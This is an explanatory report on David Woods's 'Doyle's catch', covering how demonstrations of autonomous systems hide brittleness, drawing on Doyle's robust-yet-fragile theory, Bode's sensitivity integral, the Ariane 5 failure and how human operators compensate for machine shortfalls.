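# Doyle's Catch: David Woods on the Brittleness Behind Demonstrations of Autonomy

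## What Doyle's catch says and what led to it

Doyle's catch is the warning that engineers can make almost any system work in a demonstration if they control the conditions closely enough, but real use requires more robustness than a demonstration does. David D. Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, named the warning in 2016 and applied it to autonomy, a machine's capacity to carry out a task without moment-to-moment human direction. The name refers to John C. Doyle of the California Institute of Technology, who works on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course by measuring its behaviour and correcting it.

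Woods has spent about 40 years studying how people work with automated systems in aviation, nuclear power, critical care medicine and space operations. According to his Ohio State University biography, he developed resilience engineering between 2000 and 2003 as part of the response to several NASA accidents. The field studies how systems adapt to surprise and how organisations build or lose that ability.

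The wording behind Doyle's catch predates the name. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) observed that simulation and rapid-prototyping tools had become so powerful and common that it was "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The article is about networked infrastructure, not autonomous machines. David Alderson is an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School. In the same passage, he and Doyle wrote that engineers were much better at designing and mass-producing networked devices than at predicting how those devices would behave together in the real world, so breakdowns were often cryptic and catastrophic.

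The other half of the catch, the demand for robustness, also goes back to that article. It is part of Doyle's theory of systems that are "robust yet fragile", meaning that they withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are extremely sensitive to others. Woods named the point and applied it to autonomy. Secondary accounts sometimes attribute the 2010 sentence to Woods, which leaves out Alderson and obscures what Woods added.

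His paper, "The Risks of Autonomy: Doyle's Catch", appears on pages 131 to 133 of volume 10, issue 2 of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. It has four indexed references: Woods's 2015 article on four concepts of resilience; a 2012 work by the software engineer John Allspaw on fault injection, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running system to see how the rest responds; a 2011 paper by Doyle and Marie Csete; and a 2000 paper in which Woods and Sidney Dekker discuss how to anticipate the effects of new technology. The publisher's copy is closed to general readers, and open sources establish little about the paper beyond these facts and the catch itself, so this report relies on Woods's publicly available talks and articles for his reasoning.

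### Autonomy, brittleness and the competence envelope

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, a 2013 article that Woods wrote with Bradshaw, Hoffman and others, uses a household thermostat to show that even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Once somebody sets the temperature, the thermostat can do its job without help, which the article calls self-sufficiency, and without outside control, which it calls self-directedness.

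These two sides of autonomy don't always match. If people give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant, they are trusting it too much. NASA did the opposite with its early Mars rovers. The rovers could act autonomously, but the agency feared the consequences of a failure and had a large team of engineers micromanage them.

The competence envelope is the range of situations that a system can handle well. A home thermostat's envelope includes an ordinary heated house, as long as the sensor stays calibrated. It does not include the outdoors in Antarctica, the article's example of a place home thermostats were not designed for. A brittle system's performance collapses at the edge of its envelope instead of declining gradually. *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, the abstract of a plenary lecture Woods gave in 2021, defines brittleness as "a sudden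 collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries". One cause, according to *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), is that designers may be unable to anticipate and provide for every scenario that could arise in use.

A thermostat illustrates the catch. If it were demonstrated only in a warm room, it would work every time, and nobody watching would learn the limits of its envelope, the range of conditions it can handle.

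### The expert systems of the 1980s

Woods dates his warnings about brittle autonomy to 1987. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to individual cases, typically in the form of rules, were then in fashion. He had already set out his main objection in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), while working at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center in Pittsburgh. There he described a hypothetical computer consultant and left readers to judge how closely the products of the day resembled it.

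The user starts a session with this consultant. The machine then controls the session, prompts for the data it needs and offers a solution, sometimes with a justification if the user requests one. The user accepts or overrides the solution. Designers judged such programs by whether their answers were usually correct, and treated a user's refusal to adopt the answers as a separate problem that lay with the user.

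Woods thought the refusal was often a symptom of bad design. The person gathers data for the machine and then has to filter out its poor answers, which is hard work, with little help from the machine. Someone who is responsible for an outcome but can only say yes or no may start rejecting everything, or may stop judging at all because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Recognising a wrong answer also takes expertise, and Woods worried that people would lose skills they no longer practised. He quoted a 1984 account of engineers who laid out integrated circuits with a tool of this kind. The program had to do the whole layout itself, but it stopped with five wires unconnected. The engineer, who didn't know why it had placed anything where it did, had to rethink the layout from the beginning.

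Woods proposed instead to treat the person and the machine as one system, which he called a joint cognitive system, and to test whether the pair does better than either could alone. He pointed to mathematical analyses that he, R. D. Sorkin and D. E. Robinson had made of an automated monitor and a human operator as two decision makers in series. The pair could do much better than the monitor alone, or worse, depending mostly on how much evidence the monitor needed before it raised an alarm and on the operator's workload and strategy for checking. So a monitor that was "usually correct" when tested alone could still be a bad addition to a control room. These results came from models, though, and left open how people would behave at work.

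Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, moved from the hypothetical consultant to technicians working with an expert system. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, later cited this study and several others for the finding that practitioners adapt the technology they receive to the immediate task, usually in ways its designers did not anticipate. The consultant model depends on a user who answers the machine's questions and otherwise stays out of the way, so it does not fit people who reshape the tool as they work. The finding is also a problem for demonstrations, since a demonstration that keeps to the designers' script leaves the reshaping out.

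### "A little more technology will be enough"

The disappointments extended beyond expert systems. In *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, a keynote to the Cognitive Science Society, Woods (1994) said that many organisations had struggled to turn AI research into better performance, despite technologists' claims. His examples included flight decks, air traffic control and nuclear control rooms. Automation there was often "strong, silent and non-directable". It could carry out long sequences of actions unaided, but its human supervisors could not easily see what it was doing or redirect it. This led to what Woods calls automation surprises, in which the machine does things its supervisors don't expect. Studies in aviation and medicine had found that poor feedback from the machine was an important contributor.

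The standard reply, that the next version would fix the brittleness, seems to have irritated Woods most. He mocks this belief with the phrase "A little more technology will be enough, this time". His slides, *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015), date the phrase to 1984 and print it twice along a timeline that includes industrial automation, expert systems, cockpit automation, machine learning and drones. In his 2021 plenary abstract, he wrote more soberly that people still played down brittleness on the grounds that the next advance in AI, algorithms or control theory would produce systems free of it.

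The phrase is Woods's caricature, and the slides name no developer who said it. It is also hard to refute, because any new system that is still somewhat brittle can count as another confirmation, however much better it is than the last one. A developer could fairly object that someone who investigates accidents for a living sees an unrepresentative sample of machines, and that successes that draw no attention may well outnumber the surprises. Woods still makes one solid point with the phrase, that a promise about the next version is no evidence of how either version will perform in use.

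Woods backs it with a contrast between what designers promise and what operators then meet. The list goes back to a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, and both the 2013 article and the 2015 slides reprint it. Its main entries, in paraphrase, are these:

| What designers claim | What operators experience |
|---|---|
| The machine takes over a person's task and results improve | Practice changes, and people's roles change with it |
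| Handing work to the machine frees the operator | New kinds of mental work appear, often at the wrong times |
| The machine focuses attention on the right answer | Operators have more threads to track |
| Operators need less knowledge | Operators need new knowledge and skills |
| The machine will function on its own | Success depends on teamwork with people |
| Human error goes down | New problems arise where people and machines fail to coordinate |

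The 2013 article's entry on handing work to the machine also covers workload. When technology makes a task more efficient, organisations tend to use the gain to demand more work at a faster pace. Woods and Erik Hollnagel named this pattern the law of stretched systems. The article's list summarises many field observations and shows where to look for trouble, but it contains no rates, so a reader cannot tell how often the trouble outweighs the benefit.

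### The substitution myth and the seven myths

The first row of the table describes what Woods and others call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The belief goes back to researchers who, during and after the Second World War, tried to list what humans and machines each do well so that designers could assign each function to the better performer. When it became obvious that the better performer varies with the situation, researchers proposed schemes that would shift tasks back and forth as needed. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that even these flexible schemes rest on a mistake. People and machines share many functions in a complex system, and a designer who automates one piece creates new dependencies among the rest.

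One of their examples is a household robot that does a chore "on its own". Its owner still has to set its goals, watch its progress and step in, which is a different job from doing the chore. Another is writing an essay on a computer, which is faster than using a pencil but requires different skills and depends on having power. An outsider who watches only the finished task sees a person doing the same thing better or faster, and the audience at a demonstration is in roughly the same position.

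The 2013 article was a friendly reply to a July 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force had recommended that the department abandon its debate over "levels of autonomy", the attempt to rank machines on a single scale from manual to fully independent. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, which change as the mission goes on and sometimes run at the same time, and that each may call for a different division of labour between human and computer. It also complained that developers were treating autonomy as a "widget", an add-on part, rather than as a capability of the larger system of people and machines.

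Bradshaw and colleagues built their seven myths around these complaints. Besides the ladder, the widget and the substitution myth, they rejected the ideas that autonomy is a single thing, that "autonomous systems" really are autonomous, that full autonomy would end the need for collaboration with people, and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable. They accepted that some factory jobs can do without people, and that NASA had good reason to design its Remote Agent software to run without a human in the loop, because signals take too long to travel between Earth and a distant spacecraft. But they objected to generalising from such cases. The US Navy, for instance, had based a programme on the belief that more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews.

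The passage closest to Doyle's catch disputes the claim that autonomous systems are autonomous. No machine or person can perform competently in every situation, so self-sufficiency is always relative to some set of tasks and conditions. According to the article, a program "might perform gloriously without supervision in circumstances within its competence envelope" and fail miserably once the context changes. This is nearly the same warning as the one in 2016, but it appeared three years earlier and did not carry Doyle's name.

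The article is an essay that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. The task force's agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Woods advised the task force. The article also relies partly on a forecast that, for the foreseeable future, even the brightest machines will be limited in how generally they can reason and adapt. Better machines could prove that wrong. The substitution argument would still hold, because adding a very capable machine rearranges the work around it at least as much as adding a weak one does. The claim about envelopes would also hold, but it would be weaker, since every machine would still have an edge but that edge might be a long way out. The article doesn't explain why pushing the edge outward should be so much harder than getting the machine to work in the first place, and Woods needed Doyle's ideas to explain that.

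## John Doyle's theory of systems that are robust yet fragile

Doyle's explanation begins with the word "robust," which Alderson and Doyle consider precise only when four things are specified: the system, the property that matters, the set of perturbations (the disturbances or changes the system might meet), and how closely the property has to stay the same. A property is robust if it stays invariant, by that measure, under those perturbations. Fragility is the lack of that invariance, and defining it requires the same four details.

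In the home thermostat example, the system is the thermostat, the furnace and the house. The property is the living-room temperature, which here counts as invariant if it stays within one degree of the setting. On a cold night the thermostat runs the furnace for longer, so the temperature is robust to cold weather. But if someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the thermostat measures the warm air around the lamp and shuts off the furnace, and the room gets cold. The temperature is fragile to this perturbation, though the system and the property are the same. The lamp would hardly have affected a heater that ran all night at a fixed power.

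"Robust yet fragile" therefore means that the fragility is a side effect of whatever provides the robustness, in this case the sensor. Alderson and Doyle contrast this with gratuitous fragility, which brings no benefit. Their example is a Rube Goldberg contraption, an absurd chain of parts that performs a trivial task and breaks if almost anything changes.

Alderson and Doyle define robustness broadly. They count reliability as robustness to failed components, efficiency as robustness to scarce resources, and scalability as robustness to changes in a system's size. This lets them compare very different systems. It also makes it easier to attribute most complexity to robustness, because nearly any requirement beyond basic function can count as robustness to something.

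### Why basic function is the cheap part

Alderson and Doyle's most important claim for Doyle's catch is that getting a system to do its basic job under ideal conditions usually takes "only a small fraction of the complexity" needed to keep it doing that job as its parts, surroundings and size vary. They had already connected this idea to demonstrations in *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?* (2007), where they wrote that a system needs robustness to "close the gap between the demonstration and the real thing".

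Their simplest example is a building in a virtual world such as the computer game Second Life. It has rooms, corridors and a façade, so it can organise people's activities and look good. Its walls can be one uniform material with no hidden structure, because there is no weather and nothing can fall down. A real building needs a frame to carry the load, a roof to keep out water, insulation to keep in heat, and systems for power, water and waste. Each part does some jobs badly (a waterproof roof may bear loads poorly), so much of the complexity comes from fitting the parts together. Visitors who only wanted to see the layout would learn about as much from the virtual building as from the real one.

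*Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011), which Woods cited in 2016, makes the same point with clothes. Manufacturers spin fibres into yarn, weave or knit the yarn into cloth and sew the cloth into garments. Paper is a nearly random mat of fibres, made without the yarn and cloth steps. A garment sewn from paper does well enough in a dry, quiet room, but the layers of yarn and cloth help clothes withstand rain, movement and wear.

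The Boeing 777 airliner is a harder case because it is robust as well as enormously complex. Alderson and Doyle's 2007 paper says it has over a million parts. A wind-tunnel model or a fairly simple computer simulation can capture lift, drag and propulsion, the basics of flight in ideal conditions. Alderson and Doyle locate the real complexity in the control systems, which use feedback to make the aircraft far more robust than its components. In 2010 they wrote that the 777 had flown for more than a decade without a fatality, a record that has since ended.

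Doyle doesn't dismiss simulation. The 777's designers relied heavily on modelling, along with prototypes and tests, and produced a very safe aircraft. Alderson and Doyle think this worked partly because the 777 is a bounded system, in which engineers know every part and connection before assembly. The internet is unbounded because anyone can attach a new device that follows the rules. Simulation is still useful there, but nobody can list in advance everything a simulation should include.

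None of these examples includes a measurement of the "small fraction", though there is a rough one from biology. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, only about 300 of around 4,000 genes are essential for growth in favourable laboratory conditions. Even this number is hard to interpret, because researchers usually find essential genes by removing one at a time, and a gene with a backup will look dispensable. The claim seems right as a generalisation about mature technology, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate how much work remains after a particular demonstration.

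### Ariane 5 and the complexity spiral

Protective measures can also fail against disturbances that their designers didn't plan for. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, then broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which track orientation and movement, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both failed at the same time, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry.

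Both units ran the same software. It tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit into 16 bits, and the active unit declared a failure. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup, because the backup had stopped for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. Alderson and Doyle quote a systems-engineering textbook on the irony that the code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use at that stage of the flight. (The textbook calls the failed units flight control computers, though they actually supplied data to the flight computer.) The pair was robust to a random hardware fault in either unit, but not to a mistake in the design they shared.

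Alderson and Doyle see such failures as part of a "complexity spiral". A technology or an organism exploits a new opportunity, which exposes it to new disturbances. Added complexity makes it robust to those disturbances, but also creates further opportunities and new fragilities.

Backup controllers on aircraft are a good example. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) explains how they work in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture he first gave in 1989, though he doesn't use the idea of a spiral. He estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. That is far too often for an aircraft that will crash without its controller, so designers install several copies and use the majority output. To survive *f* failures by simple majority, they need 2*f* + 1 copies, which means three for one failure and five for two.

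The copies read slightly different sensor signals, so they never agree exactly, and designers have to decide how much disagreement to allow. They can link the copies so that all of them process identical data, but then the link has to be extremely reliable and needs backups too. Voting still can't catch a design error common to every copy, as happened on Ariane 5. To address this on the A320, Airbus used two brands of microprocessor and had separate teams write the software in different languages. Dissimilar controllers disagree more often, which makes voting harder. A short demonstration flight with fresh hardware could probably manage with one controller and without these safeguards.

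The safety of modern airliners suggests that redundancy is well worth its drawbacks, and Stein doesn't claim otherwise. The spiral implies that new fragilities will appear, but they may be less serious than the old ones. Alderson and Doyle offer no general way to measure whether a given turn of the spiral leaves a system better off.

### Bode's integral formula

Engineers can calculate the trade-off exactly for feedback loops, in which a controller keeps measuring a system's output and correcting it. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published the formula in 1945 as part of his work on feedback amplifiers.

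Disturbances come at different frequencies. A slow drift is a low-frequency disturbance, and a rapid vibration is a high-frequency one. Engineers write the frequency as ω and measure it in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). At each frequency, the sensitivity S compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without feedback. If |S| is 0.1, feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth. If |S| is 1 it makes no difference, and if |S| is 2 it doubles the disturbance. S depends on the open-loop response L, which describes how a signal changes on one trip around the loop, through the controller and the system:

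S = 1 / (1 + L)

Where L is large, S is small, so strong feedback suppresses disturbances. But every loop has delays, and at some frequencies the correction arrives so late that it adds to the disturbance. There L comes close to −1, the denominator is close to zero and S is large. Bode's formula ties the good frequencies to the bad ones:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

The natural logarithm, ln, is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas have to cancel. For this to hold, according to Chen's *Principles of feedback design*, the loop must be stable both with and without the feedback connection, and L must fall off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

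Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances tenfold at every frequency from 0 to 10 rad/s. In that band ln|S| is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, so its integral is about −23. The integral over higher frequencies must then be about +23. If all of that falls in the next 10 rad/s, ln|S| has to average 2.3 there, and disturbances in that band grow tenfold. If it is spread over the next 100 rad/s, ln|S| averages only 0.23, and disturbances grow by a factor of about 1.26.

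Stein argues that a designer can't make the debt negligible by spreading it over the infinitely many higher frequencies. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. (*Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) repeats the image with the remark that "there is no free lunch".) Spreading the dirt in a thin, wide layer would require the loop to follow its design very precisely over the whole range, and real hardware doesn't. Above some frequency the structure flexes, the computer samples too slowly and the designer's model stops being accurate. Nearly all the debt therefore has to fall below that limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. If it were 40 rad/s in the example above, the debt of 23 would fall on a band of 30 rad/s, and disturbances there would grow by a factor of about 2.2.

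For unstable systems, the integral is positive and equals π times the sum of the rates at which the system's unstable motions grow. Stein's example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which in some conditions would diverge at a rate of 6 rad/s without its controller. The integral is then about 18.8, so the controller must amplify disturbances on balance. The shape that Stein chose for S, with good control up to 3 rad/s, requires another 3 in amplification to offset the reduction. Averaged over the aircraft's available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, the total is about 0.55, so the controller must amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least about 1.7. This was too much for the standard military stability margins. Several teams looked for an acceptable controller and found none, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption. The teams had used automated design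 tools that hid the limit, and they recognised it late in the project.

The effect also appears in satellites. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy modelled the controller of a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft, and raised the controller's bandwidth from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value. Faster controllers suppressed slow disturbances better, but the worst amplification rose from 1.34 to 3.29, mostly in a "penalty region" between 1 and 2 rad/s. A slower controller can therefore point a satellite more accurately if many of the disturbances lie in that region. Ruth and colleagues report that engineers have used this analysis to retune several NASA science satellites.

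The condition about high frequencies matters for simulations. If L falls off only as 1/ω, as in the simplest textbook loop, |S| can stay below 1 at every frequency, which means the loop doesn't amplify disturbances at any of them. Chen notes that practical mechanical systems usually fall off faster because motors, for instance, take in a force and produce a position. A simulation that leaves out such lags can show a controller reducing disturbances at every frequency when no one could build a controller that does so.

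### What is proved and what is analogy

Bode's formula is a theorem about linear loops, whose response doubles if the disturbance doubles. Real machines are linear only within limits, and their behavior can get worse beyond them. In a simulation of an X-29 controller, Stein gave the aircraft larger and larger commands. It followed the small ones, with a lot of overshoot. Once the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. This is brittleness in Woods's sense, and the linear formula alone wouldn't have shown how large a command would cause it.

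The formula shows that making a system more robust to some disturbances makes it more fragile to others. It doesn't show that robustness takes far more complexity than basic function does, because it doesn't include the number of parts. The support for that claim comes from the examples of buildings, garments and aircraft.

Alderson and Doyle group Bode's formula with other hard limits, such as Claude Shannon's limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry and Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will halt. They concede that these results rest on separate assumptions and provide "a poor foundation for an integrated theory of robustness". Doyle and Csete write that mathematicians can make versions of the trade-offs precise, but they call the claim that complex systems need layers to balance these trade-offs "more speculative".

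For organisms, networks and organisations, the theory relies on many examples. For example, Alderson and Doyle regard diabetes and obesity as side effects of the controls that kept glucose flowing to hunter-gatherers' brains during a fast. The examples are often persuasive, but Doyle and his co-authors chose them to illustrate the idea and don't count the cases in which a fix made a system more robust without creating serious fragility.

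Physicists who study "scale-free" networks, in which a few hubs have very many links, offer a rival theory. A 2000 paper in *Nature* modelled the internet's routers this way and concluded that attacks on the hubs could cripple it. Alderson and Doyle object that a router can handle a few fast connections or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. The best-connected routers therefore sit at the edge of the network, where they gather slow traffic from users. Losing one causes a local outage. By their account, the physicists reply that simple models rightly leave out inessential detail, as thermodynamics does. Alderson and Doyle answer that a network's organisation is essential. Their point about routers is concrete and hard to rebut, but it counts against the rival model more than it supports their own claim about complexity.

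They acknowledge the paper's most serious limitation, that it doesn't explicitly address the human and policy issues that can dominate the technology. For those issues, they refer readers to work on security, economics and resilience, including a 2006 book on resilience engineering that Woods co-edited. They draw on this literature to warn that persistent "human error" is often a symptom of a badly designed system, which is close to what Woods argued about expert systems in 1985.

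## The argument from demonstrations to hidden brittleness

Doyle's theory is mostly about how machines and organisms are built. Woods combined it with his observations of people working with machines to draw a conclusion about how much a good demonstration proves. He doesn't set out this argument in numbered steps in his open talks and articles, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Modern tools make it easy to demonstrate a system under idealised conditions.
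2. Most of the work of making a system robust deals with conditions that such a demonstration leaves out.
3. Real settings keep producing surprises at the edges of the competence envelope, because resources are finite and conditions change.
4. People quietly make up for a machine's shortfalls, so even a record of real use understates its brittleness.

Conclusion: success in demonstrations, and often in early use, overstates what a system can do.

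Being easy to stage would alone make demonstrations weak evidence, but not misleading in any particular direction. Woods relies on the surprises to show that demonstrations overstate competence. To extend the point to machines already in use, he also relies on the fact that people compensate for the machines' weaknesses.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a machine succeeds in 99.9% of cases inside its envelope and 20% of cases outside it. Its demonstration includes only cases inside the envelope. In real use, 5% of cases fall outside, and people rescue nine in ten of the machine's failures in those cases. All these numbers are invented, as are the later variations on them. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 cases.

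| Setting | Failures inside the envelope | Failures outside it | Rescues | Failures on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 (0.1%) |
| Real use, no help | 9.5 | 400 | 0 | 409.5 (about 4.1%) |
| Real use, people helping | 9.5 | 400 | 360 | 49.5 (about 0.5%) |

Running the same demonstration a million times would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. The record of real use is closer to the truth, but a manager who mistook the 0.5% for the machine's own failure rate might decide that the people were unnecessary, even though failures would rise about eightfold without them.

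In 1999, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, published a formula with the same structure. They borrowed its terms from materials science. Hardness, H, is the level of performance while conditions stay within tolerance, and ductility, D, is the level outside tolerance. If x is the condition that varies and T is the set of values within tolerance, then:

Utility = P[x ∈ T] · H · U(normal operation) + P[x ∉ T] · D · U(robust)

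P stands for probability, and the two U terms express how much the user values the system in normal operation and outside it. If both U terms are 1, the machine in the example has a utility of 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.959, which matches its failure rate of 4.1%. In the demonstration, P[x ∉ T] is zero, so D doesn't affect the utility, whatever its value.

Bush and colleagues define brittleness as H divided by D. For the machine alone, this ratio is about 5. With people helping, success outside the envelope rises to 92% and the ratio falls to about 1.1, so the system in the operating record is much less brittle than the machine alone. Using success rates for H and D is a simplification, because the original definition uses areas under a performance curve. The ratio also misses part of what Woods means by brittleness, because a gradual decline in performance and a sudden drop can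 have the same area under the curve.

The formula implies that a buyer who relies on demonstrations can choose the worse machine. Suppose a rival machine succeeds in 99% of inside cases and 60% of outside cases. It fails ten times as often as the first machine in a demonstration, but in real use without help it fails in about 3% of cases, compared with 4.1% for the first machine.

### How far broader testing helps

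The claim that modern tools make demonstrations easy needs little defence. The claim about robustness rests on Doyle's examples. Alderson and Doyle also note that backups protect a system from failures of its own parts but not from the outside world, and that most of a system's complexity comes from coping with the outside world. In a demonstration, the organiser controls that outside world. Alderson and Doyle add that acting appropriately usually takes far more complexity than sensing does, so a machine that only spots a hazard in a demonstration has shown the easier part.

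A developer can reply that testing doesn't have to stop at an idealised demonstration. That's a good reply when outside cases are common. In the example, testers who drew 100 cases at random from real use would have a 99% chance of including at least one outside case. But if only one case in 10,000 fell outside, the chance would be 1%.

Rare failures matter most where they can kill someone. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes research concluding that existing fleets of self-driving cars would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety, so developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" before release. A larger fleet can accumulate those miles after release, but the public is then part of the test.

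Testers can also look for hard cases instead of waiting for them. According to *Autonomics* (2019), tests of autonomous systems aim to cover the machine's possible actions, its components and code, and the conditions that people already know or predict. This leaves out conditions that nobody has thought of. *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems* (2026) describes one way to find more conditions to test, in which people from outside the field watch videos of machines and look for unstated assumptions. Students watching a humanlike industrial robot noticed that one joint turned more than 360 degrees, which a human joint can't do. They could then ask whether the design broke a requirement or sensibly left out an unnecessary one. The method takes few resources, but a handful of classroom examples don't show how many failures it would prevent.

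Fault injection goes further because engineers break parts of the real system while it runs. Woods welcomes this practice in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, which he wrote for a 2016 guide to resilience. He praises operators of digital infrastructure who "embrace" small failures even during important periods of operation. They learn from these failures which skills and tools help people recognise an anomaly and stop it spreading. The operators expect the next anomaly to be quite different from the last, so Woods values the practice mainly as a way to build general skills and doesn't treat it as proof that a system is safe.

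Fault injection can even hide a weakness. Chaos Monkey is a program that shuts down virtual machines unexpectedly, so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. *The danger of hidden functional roles* (2021), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, points out that shutting machines down also replaces old ones with fresh ones. If a service had a fault that appeared only after a machine had run for a long time, Chaos Monkey would keep shutting machines down before anyone saw it. The fault could then appear if managers temporarily banned new code and turned off Chaos Monkey to reduce risk.

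### Why surprises continue

Woods derives the surprises from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) applies them to the promise that "next time" engineers will build the system properly. The engineers will again be short of time or staff and cut corners, and the system will again change in ways that invalidate their design assumptions.

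In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods distinguishes two kinds of surprise. In the first, people know about a type of event but misjudge how often it happens, as when Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. In the second, which he calls model surprise, events don't fit people's understanding of the world at all. Better statistics would help with the floods, but people may not know to count the events that cause a model surprise.

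The obvious objection is that later versions widen the envelope. If a new version of the machine in the example cut outside cases from 5% to 1%, unaided failures would fall from about 4.1% to 0.9%. Woods (2025) answers in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* that messiness (troubles such as congestion, conflict and failures that spread) is "conserved" through changes meant to improve a system.

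Woods (2019) illustrates how this can happen with the example of a computing service. Its builders imagined one use for it but left many others possible. Other developers exploited the service in ways that caused new kinds of failure, which it had no defences against, and eventually "brought the system to its knees". In the numerical example, users would give the better machine harder work until more of their cases again fell outside its envelope.

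That plausibly describes how people respond to better tools, but "conserved" is too strong. Bode's formula shows that a particular quantity is conserved in a particular class of feedback loop. No such law makes users push the share of outside cases all the way back to 5%. Finite resources and continuing change imply that surprises will occur, but not whether they will affect one case in twenty or one in a million.

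Woods also sharply criticises the use of track records. In slides called *Resilience is a Verb*, he lists three arguments organisations use to dismiss the need to prepare for surprise: that breakdowns are rare, that a record of improvement shows they are becoming rarer or milder, and that people respond badly only because they fail to follow the rules. He calls all three wrong "empirically, technically, & theoretically". The first two deserve more credit than that. A long record of improvement is evidence about the conditions in which an organisation compiled it, and if those conditions change slowly, it is also good evidence about next year.

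### How people hide a machine's shortfalls

In his 2019 slides, Woods asks why systems don't fail more often if they are so brittle. He answers that some people, in some roles, keep noticing trouble and adapting to it. His "law of fluency" holds that people who do this well make the work look easy, which hides how difficult it was. Woods presents it as a repeated empirical finding that systems as designed are "more brittle than stakeholders realize" but fail less often because people fill the gaps.

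Some of this work is improvisation. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes operators who face a completely new failure, work out what to do on the spot and change the system to get it working again. Other work happens before a crisis. In the Increment interview, Woods mentions studies in which anaesthetists noticed signs that a crisis had become more likely and prepared for it. If the preparation works, the patient is fine and there may be no incident to record.

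Aviation provides some evidence. Woods summarises a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 incidents and accidents. Flight crews played a central part in resolving automation's misbehaviour, largely by changing which automated systems were doing what. The re-analysis also found that an automated system, like a crew, can hide another system's misbehaviour by compensating for it. This can put the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew will find it even harder to recover.

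All 18 flights went wrong, however, so they can't show how often crews quietly prevent an incident. An organisation would need to know this rate, the "nine in ten" in the numerical example, and could get it only by logging successful interventions as well as failures.

People are brittle too. They get tired, misread displays and sometimes interfere with a machine that was doing well. Woods accepts this, and his example of brittleness in the Increment interview is a human organisation, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In early 2020 it sent hospitals new guidance on COVID-19 several times a day, faster than they could absorb it. *You've Lost That Process Feeling* (Woods and Nolan, 2021) cites "Woods' Theorem", which holds that as a system grows more complex, any single agent's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate, whether that agent is an engineer or a program.

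The objection still limits the argument's conclusion. In the example, people make 360 rescues per 10,000 cases. Removing them would reduce failures only if they spoiled more than about 3.8% of the routine cases that the machine would have handled correctly, which would be unusually clumsy. But if only one case in 1,000 fell outside the envelope, the threshold would be about 0.07%, or one routine case in 1,400, and careful people might well exceed it. Woods's argument shows that a manager should find out what the people are doing before removing them, but whether to keep them depends on how many cases they rescue and how many they spoil, and he doesn't give those numbers.

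Woods and Nolan go further and call people "the only agents that can detect, analyze, and fix novel problems". This was a judgement about the software of 2021, and Woods's theory doesn't depend on it. He says that all adaptive systems, including biological ones, need the ability to adapt at the boundaries, and that engineers can build it into systems with autonomous capabilities.

### Graceful extensibility

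Woods calls this ability graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch performance at the boundaries when surprise occurs. According to Surfing Complexity's *Resilience* (2025), the name combines "graceful degradation" with the "extensibility" of software. Woods offers it as the remedy for brittleness and distinguishes it from robustness, which engineers build against threats they understand. A hospital with a backup generator is robust to a power cut, but to cope with a disease no one has seen before, it needs staff who can change how they work.

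Woods's example is NASA's Mission Control, which constantly practised dealing with anomalies. He says the purpose was to rehearse teamwork for events the controllers had not anticipated, and that the particular failures in the exercises mattered less.

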